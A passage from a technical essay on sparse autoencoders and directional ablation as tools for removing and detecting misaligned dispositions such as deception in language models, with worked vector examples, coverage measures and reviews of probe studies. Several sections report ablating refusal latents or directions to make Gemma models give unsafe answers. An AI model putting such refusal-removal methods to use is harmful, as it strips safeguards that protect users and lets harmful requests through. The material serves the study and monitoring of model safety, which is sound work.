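This removes 64% of the shared part and none of the medical part. It also adds a negative amount of the gender direction to an answer unrelated to gender. Projecting out p removes all the shared part and leaves 0.6u₂. Projecting out the span of d₁, d₂ and d₃ removes everything.

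The table adds two cases. One is a misaligned answer on a fourth topic, d₄ = 0.8p + 0.6u₄, whose latent the developer has not found. The other is a harmless medical answer with activation u₂, on which none of the three latents is active.

| Intervention | What remains of d₂ | Shared part removed from d₄ | Squared length that u₂ keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set latent 1 to zero | d₂ | 0% | 100% |
| Set all three latents to zero | nothing | 0% | 100% |
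| Project out d₁ | 0.288p + 0.6u₂ − 0.384u₁ | 64% | 100% |
| Project out p | 0.6u₂ | 100% | 100% |
| Project out the average of the three | 0.4u₂ − 0.2u₁ − 0.2u₃ | 84% | 95% |
| Project out the span of the three | nothing | 84% | 28% |

The average of the three directions has a cosine of 0.92 with p, but projecting out this average still removes all of p from each of the three kinds of answer. A difference in means equals the average if the three kinds are equally common and the aligned answers average to zero. It equals p if the aligned answers cover the same topics in the same way, because the topics then cancel. A developer can therefore remove the shared part even if no latent in the dictionary represents it.

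### When each intervention should work

The right direction to project out depends on which part of the activation the later layers use to produce the behaviour. If they respond to p, projecting out p or the average should work. Projecting out d₁ leaves 36% of the signal in d₂, which may be enough to cause a misaligned answer on some prompts but not others. The developer would then see a large but incomplete reduction in misaligned answers.

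The specific parts could be ways of behaving rather than topics. For example, p could stand for deception in general and the u's for particular ways of deceiving. If the later layers responded only to the u's, projecting out p would achieve nothing, and the developer would have to remove each u. If either p or the u's were enough to cause the behaviour, the developer would have to remove both.

Latent ablation disturbs the model least on harmless text, because it changes only the tokens on which the latent is active. For the same reason, it misses every case that activates a different latent. Absorption makes this worse, because even if the dictionary has a latent for p, that latent may be inactive on medical answers, where latent 2 activates instead. Setting the latent for p to zero then leaves 0.8p in d₂.

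Directional ablation acts on every token, so it covers cases that no one has found, but it also alters harmless activations that have a component along the direction. Ablating a subspace removes more of these activations. In the example, removing the span takes away 72% of the squared length of a harmless medical activation, so the model might become worse at medicine.

Real latents also interact, so their separate effects may not add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tried to rank combinations of latents by their effect on a model's answers to exam questions. Adding up the effects of single latents gave a rank fidelity of 0.59, and allowing for interactions between pairs raised it to 0.78. A developer who plans to ablate twenty latents therefore has to test all twenty together.

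Ablating several latents together can have large effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated sets of latents selected for particular tasks, and accuracy on those tasks fell by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. Each drop was larger than the average drop from ablating other latents with similar activity. According to the paper, this does not show that every latent in a set is necessary.

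### Hundreds of latents against one direction

The closest real test of these predictions concerns refusal. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) describes attempts to stop Gemma 2 9B from refusing harmful requests. They calculated a refusal direction at layer 20, ranked an SAE's roughly 16,000 latents by cosine similarity to it, and set the top ones to zero. An attempt counted as successful if the answer was unsafe and coherent.

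No single latent controlled refusal by itself. Ablating the one most closely aligned with refusal produced unsafe, coherent answers to at most 4% of requests, and the average for single latents near the top of the ranking was below 0.2%. Ablating 400 together raised the rate to 13.5%, and ablating 1,600 raised it to 20.9%, compared with about 1.5% for 1,600 random latents.

We would see this if refusal had split into many latents, but also if hundreds of unrelated latents each overlapped slightly with the refusal direction. The geometry suggests that much of the list consists of such unrelated latents. The top 400 latents span a subspace that contains 68% of the refusal direction's length, about twice what a random subspace of that size would contain in a model with 3,584 dimensions. The top 1,600 span one that contains 84%, but adding 1,200 random directions to the top 400 would bring the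 figure to about 82%.

Luo and colleagues then compared latent ablation with steering against the refusal direction, keeping the size of the change to the activations the same for both. When they spread the steering over all the layers, as is common, latent ablation produced 7 to 10 percentage points more unsafe answers. But latent ablation changes only one layer, so they also steered at layer 20 alone, using either the full refusal direction or only the part of it inside the latents' span.

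| Relative size of change | Latents ablated | Unsafe answers, latent ablation | Full direction, same layer | Part inside the span, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 400 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 800 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 1,600 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The advantage of latent ablation came from comparing an intervention at one layer with an intervention at many. When the change was largest, the model also scored 12 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with latent ablation than with same-layer steering.

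The example shows why a direction might be more efficient. Setting latent 2 to zero on d₂ changes the activation by a vector of length 1 to remove 0.8 of p, because it also removes the specific part. Projecting out p removes the same amount with a change of length 0.8. The comparison is not quite like for like, though, because steering can also push the activation past zero and towards compliance, which setting latents to zero cannot do.

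Latent ablation beat all-layer steering by 30 to 38 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and it also had a large advantage in Gemma 2 27B. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the same-layer comparison in those models, so it is unclear whether the advantage would remain under that comparison. The better method also depends on the goal. When they strengthened refusal in Gemma 2 9B until the model complied with at most 30% of harmful requests, adding the direction lowered the GSM8K score by 3 points, while amplifying the latents lowered it by 19.

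### What a larger dictionary changes

If a larger dictionary offers more latents for one disposition, a developer might hope to choose those with the fewest side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether this is possible when adding latents' directions rather than ablating them. For each of 300 latents, Duan measured how consistent the effect on the model's predictions was across contexts, and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to its size. Duan then tried to predict these results from properties known in advance, such as how close the latent's direction was to its nearest neighbours.

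Most of the experiments used different models with different SAEs, but one compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Side effects were predictable with both. Compared with a predictor that used only how often a latent fires, the rank correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.45 higher in the smaller dictionary and 0.42 higher in the larger.

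Choosing latents on this basis worked less well in the larger dictionary. In the smaller one, 25 latents with good predictions disturbed 0.209 later latents per unit of effect, compared with 0.281 for 25 with bad predictions. In the larger one, the figures were 0.248 and 0.293, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). With groups this small, the gaps in the two dictionaries may not really differ. Duan also sampled latents of all kinds and did not follow any of them as they split, so we can learn little from this result about misalignment or refusal in particular.

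Splitting could also make an important latent look unimportant. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, scored latents by how strongly their directions would influence the next layer's attention heads. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents passed a threshold for specialising in looking up particular information, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAE had twice as many latents. They suggest feature splitting as one reason for the difference. If a larger dictionary splits a vector x into αx and (1 − α)x, the latent with direction αx gets only a fraction α of x's score and may miss the threshold.

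The derivation omits a step of their own method, which rescales each direction to a standard size before scoring it and would cancel the factor α. Dilution is still possible if the narrower latents point in different directions, as they do in the example. An attention head that responds only to p would give each dᵢ 0.8 times the score of p, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude all three. If a researcher instead averages the effect of ablating a latent over all misaligned answers, each of the three accounts for about a third of the total effect, because each is active on a third of the answers.

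Liu and Deng also tested latents by setting them to zero. On the prompt that activated a latent most, this changed the model's score for the token most closely associated with that latent by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.02 to 0.13 for a control latent of similar size that was active at the same position. The control is good, but testing a latent on the prompt that activates it most would make latent 2 in the example appear to control misalignment completely, because the test leaves out all the other cases.

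### Ablation during training

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can ablate before the disposition forms. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects the directions of unwanted concepts out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. This is meant to keep the model from learning to use those directions, so that it can later run without the ablation.

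The effect on learning follows from the formula for directional ablation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the ablated activation h′, then the gradient with respect to the original activation h is

g − (r·g)r

which has no component along r. Training therefore gives the earlier layers no reason to write anything along r at that point. Nadaf's projection of the persona subspace during fine-tuning worked in this way.

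If a developer projects out only d₁, d₂ keeps 59% of its squared length, and training can still produce misaligned medical answers through what remains. Projecting out p would block the part common to all topics, but not a solution that relies on the parts specific to each topic.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on selected latents is a gentler alternative, because harmless uses of those latents can continue at their old level. In the example, however, penalizing three latents would leave the fourth free to grow, which is one way misalignment could have returned with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest constraining a larger subspace or several layers, which would block more of the ways misalignment can return but bring back some of the drawbacks of subspace ablation.

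### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can remove exactly what it should at one layer without removing the behaviour, because other parts of the network compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and might therefore encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text, but the repair was imperfect and varied a lot.

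Compensation need not involve a backup that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal from these neurons between its normal value (λ = 1), a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) and the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of later parts of the network. For 68 of 81 directions, the contribution changed with λ in a reliable way, roughly according to

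E = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for each direction. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which means that they were already working against the signal before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights.

Suppose the main neuron adds 5 to the score for the right verdict, a counterweight subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 4, for a total of 7. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's response to it, so the total falls to 4, a drop of 3 rather than 5, even though no backup has switched on. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted those at intermediate values fairly well, which favours this explanation over a backup that starts at some threshold. The experiments cover only single-word verdicts, and a long deceptive answer gives later layers and tokens many more chances to restore what was removed.

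The same work shows that setting something to zero may not remove its signal. If a neuron's value is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, the neutral value is 5. Zero lies five times as far from neutral as the value for false statements does, so the later layers receive a greatly exaggerated signal of falsehood. Directional ablation has the same problem when harmless activations have a large average component m along r. A developer can avoid it by setting the component to m instead of zero:

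h′ = h − (r·h − m)r

Later layers can also rebuild a direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) ablated directions for various concepts at different depths and measured how well each concept could still be distinguished at the final layer. Ablating at the deepest site worked best in 40 of 42 cases, which is consistent with rebuilding because it leaves the fewest later layers to restore the concept. Even the best single site suppressed the concept only partly. Ablating more sites helped in some models, but in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, ablating all the sites suppressed the concept less than ablating the best one in all 26 cases.

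Luo and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Ablating the top 800 latents produced unsafe answers 7.5% of the time at layer 10 and 29% of the time at layer 30, even though it changed the activations less at layer 30. But each layer has its own SAE, so the layer 30 latents may simply have been better aligned with refusal. In Nadaf's models, the persona directions also formed again after an edit to the weights.

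### What the latents leave out

Each activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error e. When researchers set a latent to zero, they usually keep e, because dropping it would damage the model in ways unrelated to the latent. Any part of the disposition that lies in e therefore survives, even if they zero every relevant latent.

The sparsity penalty makes some leakage likely. Suppose the activation is d₂ and latent 2 reconstructs it with coefficient f. The loss is

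(1 − f)² + λf

where λ is now the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9 and the error is 0.1d₂. Setting the latent to zero therefore leaves a tenth of the misaligned activation behind. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and avoid this particular leak, but they still miss features that have no latent.

The model uses information in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) added parts of the error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B and found that each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. For this reason, *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), which ablated groups of latents in a physics network, treats the measured performance losses as lower bounds on how much the network relies on what the latents represent.

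Low reconstruction error does not reliably show that latents will be good for interventions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs at the same layer and found that neither the size of the error nor the number of active latents consistently predicted how well steering reduced jailbreaks without making the model less useful. Even a small error could contain the part of the activation that matters. Directional ablation avoids this problem at the layer where it is applied, because it acts on the whole activation, including e.

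### What to test after an ablation

The most important test is whether the behaviour is gone in cases that weren't used to choose the latents or directions. In the example, the developer would need to test a fourth topic on which the model gave misaligned answers, because ablating the three latents would look perfect in tests on gender, medicine and finance. Tests of refusal should include prompts that the model refuses for reasons unrelated to safety, since Gemma still refused some of these after a safety direction was removed.

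A developer should test the model's answers, not only a probe's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that a probe at the last token often registered no change even when ablating a latent had an effect, nearly always because the latent was active only at earlier tokens. The developer should also check that the answers are coherent. When Luo and colleagues ablated 3,200 latents, only 31% of the answers were coherent. A human reader reviewed 30 incoherent answers that the safety classifier had labelled unsafe and judged all 30 meaningless.

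One automatic judge is not enough, even for answers that pass a coherence check. After 1,600 latents were ablated in Gemma 2 2B, one judge rated 48% of answers unsafe, but a second judge, which checked whether answers carried out the harmful request, found that 0.8% did. A judge could also err in the other direction by counting broken answers as safe, which would make a removal look successful.

Developers should also test general abilities in more than one way. Ablating 1,600 random latents in Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by only one percentage point, but cut its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, from 70% to 38%. Developers should add harmless questions on subjects the removed directions might represent, such as ordinary medical questions in the example. They also need a control that ablates other latents or directions of similar size and activity,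 to separate the effect of removing the chosen ones from the effect of disturbing the model.

An ablation can make the behaviour worse. When Li and colleagues removed a direction taken from a different fine-tune, misalignment more than tripled. If the behaviour persists or gets worse, measuring the component along p at each layer can help explain why.

| Component along p after the ablation | Likely explanation |
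|---|---|
| Still present at the edited layer, in the reconstruction | Other latents carry the shared part |
| Still present at the edited layer, in the error | The SAE did not capture all of it |
| Absent at the edited layer, present later | Later layers rebuilt it |
| Absent at every layer | The behaviour can also use other directions |

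## How to measure coverage of a disposition

A developer who has ablated every misalignment latent they could find still needs to know how much of the misalignment those latents accounted for. The coverage of a set of latents or directions is the share of a disposition's occurrences that the set detects or controls. If a model deceives users in 1,000 conversations and at least one latent in the set is active in 700 of them, the set's detection coverage is 70%. Its control coverage could be lower, since a latent can be active during a lie without helping to cause it.

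The number of latents is a poor guide to coverage. Suppose three latents detect misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance, which together make up 60% of all misaligned answers. In a larger dictionary, each might split into four narrower latents, but the resulting twelve would still cover 60%. If the larger dictionary instead keeps the three and adds a novel latent for legal advice, which accounts for another 15%, the four latents cover 75%. Coverage can also fall as the dictionary grows. If a narrow latent that nobody has noticed absorbs some of the answers the original three used to detect, amounting to a tenth of all misaligned answers, those three cover only 50%.

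### What dictionaries leave out

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of related concepts. They gave the model a short phrase that named a concept, such as a famous physicist, and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

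They then compared 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had their own latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below the inverse of the number of live latents (those that fire at least once in ten million tokens). A concept with frequency f therefore needs a dictionary with roughly 1/f live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, so it would tend to miss concepts much rarer than one token in 12 million.

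Synthetic data show the same bias towards common features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on sums of 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

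Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in 100,000, and an average conversation has 1,000 tokens. If a deception latent would be active on only one token of each deceptive conversation, it would be active on one token in 100 million. By the rule above, finding it would take about 100 million live latents, eight times as many as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAEs for the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) have about one million latents. But if the latent would be active on all 1,000 tokens of each deceptive conversation, it would be active on one token in 100,000, and 100,000 live latents might be enough. Templeton and colleagues derived the rule from single words, so we can't tell from it which figure is closer for a disposition.

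A developer might need fewer latents if the SAE's training data contained more deception. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the number of times a concept appears matters in the SAE's training data or in the model's, because the two were so similar. Results from Google DeepMind in 2025 are mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fine-tuning SAEs on chat data gave them better latents for detecting harmful requests. Including their detectors' training prompts in that data made no significant further difference.

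A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, a latent for false statements and one for persuasion might jointly express deception. A search for a single deception latent would then fail, although a probe that combined the two could succeed. Ablating both latents would also affect how the model processes harmless text such as fiction and advertising, where they would also be active.

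### Four measures

| Measure | Best result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the share of labelled cases that the set detects | 100%, with few false alarms | Kinds of case that nobody has labelled |
| Accuracy of a new probe trained after ablation | AUC of 0.5 | Non-linear signals, and signals at other layers or tokens |
| Share of the behavioural effect that ablation removes | 100%, with other abilities intact | Rare kinds of case, and mechanisms that are inactive during the test |
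| Novel relevant latents per doubling of the dictionary | None over many doublings | Anything too rare for the largest dictionary |

Recall means little without a limit on false alarms. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, and found an AUC of 0.94, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, it detected only 30% of the harmful ones. Recall can also fall sharply when the model changes. At the same false-alarm rate, a harm direction from the base version of Gemma 3 1B detected 18% of harmful requests in the chat version, while a direction fitted to the chat version detected 75%. The AUC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.92. Developers should therefore measure recall again after further training.

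A large dictionary can also produce high recall by luck. Suppose a researcher has ten deceptive and ten honest answers. A latent that fired on half of all answers at random would have about a one in a million chance (2⁻²⁰) of separating them perfectly, so a dictionary with a million such latents would probably contain one or two that did. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found in image models that scores for matching latents to labelled concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even when the SAEs were untrained, so it subtracts the untrained score. Researchers can also guard against lucky matches by choosing latents on one set of cases and measuring recall on another. This would also expose latents that resemble a concept but never fire when it is present, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats as a separate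 failure to check for in public SAEs.

It is encouraging when a new probe performs at chance after an ablation, but for harmful intent this result depended on which tokens the probe used and which vector the researcher had removed. The ablation may have worked even if the probe still performs well, because the model may not use the remaining signal.

A related measure estimates how much the whole dictionary leaves out by comparing a probe on the full activations with one on the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues did this for harmful requests, using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on test prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on different data sets with new jailbreaks.

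For the behavioural measure, let r₀ be the rate of misbehaviour in a model without the disposition, r the rate in the model with it, and r′ the rate after ablation. The share removed is

(r − r′) / (r − r₀)

If ablation cuts the rate of misbehaviour from 20% to 5% and r₀ is zero, coverage is 75%. That could mean the ablation stopped three quarters of every kind of misbehaviour, or that it stopped three equally common kinds completely and left a fourth untouched. Developers should therefore calculate coverage for each kind separately. Even 100% coverage may not mean the disposition is gone. Some of Soligo and Turner's models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the weights that training had added.

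The fourth measure requires a series of dictionaries for the same layer, each twice the size of the last. At each step, the researcher finds the latents that detect or affect the disposition and counts the novel ones, which have no close match in the smaller dictionary. Because a cosine threshold can misclassify latents, the researcher should also check that the novel latents fire on cases the smaller dictionary's latents missed. Leask and colleagues made a similar check on reconstruction and found that the smaller SAE's errors were generally larger on inputs where the 657 novel latents fired.

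If the count of novel relevant latents falls to zero, the search may be complete, or the remaining cases may be too rare to have latents yet. By the frequency rule, doubling from 10 to 20 million live latents mainly adds concepts that occur between once in 10 million and once in 20 million tokens. A disposition that appears once in a billion tokens would need almost seven doublings from 10 million, so two or three doublings without a new relevant latent are weak evidence that the search is complete.

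The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance in training. *Position* (2025) reports that dictionary size and how common a feature is affect whether SAEs learn it consistently from one training run to the next. A researcher should therefore train SAEs of each size from several random starting points. *Gemma Scope 2* would allow a modest version of this test. At selected layers, it has SAEs of four sizes, from about 16,000 to one million latents, with extra random starts for one setting.

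### What a perfect score establishes

Suppose a detector catches all of 60 independent deceptive answers. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is

(1 − m)⁶⁰

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 60 independent cases is (1 − m)^60, which equals 0.05 when m is 0.049. A perfect score on 60 cases therefore still allows a miss rate of up to about 5% at 95% confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to 7.7%. For n cases without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

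Test answers can easily fail to be independent. If the 60 answers came from five paraphrases of each of 12 scenarios, and all paraphrases of a scenario gave the same result, the test would amount to 12 cases and could not rule out a miss rate of 22%. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It trained a probe on 600 examples and tested it on 400 others, but some content appeared in both sets, so the scores do not measure how well the probe handles new content.

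The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the 60 answers represent the kinds of deception that account for 80% of cases in use, and the detector misses every case of the remaining kinds. Its overall miss rate is then at least 20% and, given the test result, could be as high as 24%. Testing thousands more answers of the same kinds would reduce only the extra four points. Deception probes often do miss types of lie that were absent from their training data.

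Natural cases of a rare disposition are hard to collect. If a model deceives in one conversation in 100,000, a developer would have to check about six million conversations to find 60 cases. Most tests will therefore use cases that someone has provoked or written, which may differ from natural ones.

### Latents and probes as detectors

If a few latents covered a disposition well, a detector built from them should match a supervised probe on the raw activations, and perhaps beat it when labelled cases are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They measured whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the available methods helps a researcher who picks the best method on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks,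 and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes gave no average gain when data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with shifted test data, they generalised worse than logistic regression. Varying the dictionary size from 16,000 to one million latents made little difference.

Smith and colleagues reached a similar result for harmful requests, which are closer to a disposition. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks and some that only looked harmful, then tested them on other data sets with different jailbreaks. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE latents could not fit even the training data, while combinations of about 20 fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

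They had expected a detector that uses only a few latents to generalise better, because it has less room to learn irrelevant cues. One explanation is that the dictionary lacks some of the latents the detector needs, and the loss from using the reconstruction supports this. But harmful intent may also be too complicated to express with a few latents, or latents for irrelevant cues may be as easy to select as the relevant ones.

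Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, had more success with an SAE of about 512,000 latents for GPT-4o. They took each latent's highest value in a passage and trained a probe on the 1,000 most useful latents. These probes outperformed probes on the last token's raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, but they generalised worse in two of four tests on a different kind of data. Part of their advantage probably came from reading every token. Smith and colleagues note that in Kantamneni's experiments such SAE probes did not consistently beat probes that use attention to read the whole text.

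Their results also show why a count of latents is misleading. Although 1,000 latents were roughly optimal across data sizes, ten were competitive at detecting harassment when there was enough training data, so most of the other 990 must have added little to that task.

Supervised probes still outperform SAEs in newer work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used synthetic activations with known features, so neither wrong labels nor vague concepts could explain a difference. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. However, the probes had the advantage of correct labels, and they covered only the 4,096 most common features, so the comparison does not extend to rare ones.

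Supervised probes may need only a few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten examples of dishonesty from Llama 3.3 70B. Using 340 honest examples, rather than as few as the dishonest ones, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average. Using many more negative examples than positive ones also helped with spam detection. On that task, an SAE with 262,000 latents did worse than one with 16,000. Doubling the number of spam examples with ones written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many generated examples reduced performance. A probe trained on so few examples of dishonesty may still recognise only the kinds they contain.

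After its negative results, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. It still released *Gemma Scope 2*, whose SAEs use Matryoshka training and have versions fine-tuned on chat data. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes the team's wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods it could test on measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals.

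SAEs need no labels, so they may still help with cases that recall leaves out. While building their data set, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have learned this cue without anyone noticing, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems using simpler methods. A developer could likewise search for unexpected kinds of deception by reading texts that activate suspicious latents. They could then label some examples, add them to a probe's training data, and measure its recall on fresh cases of the new kind.
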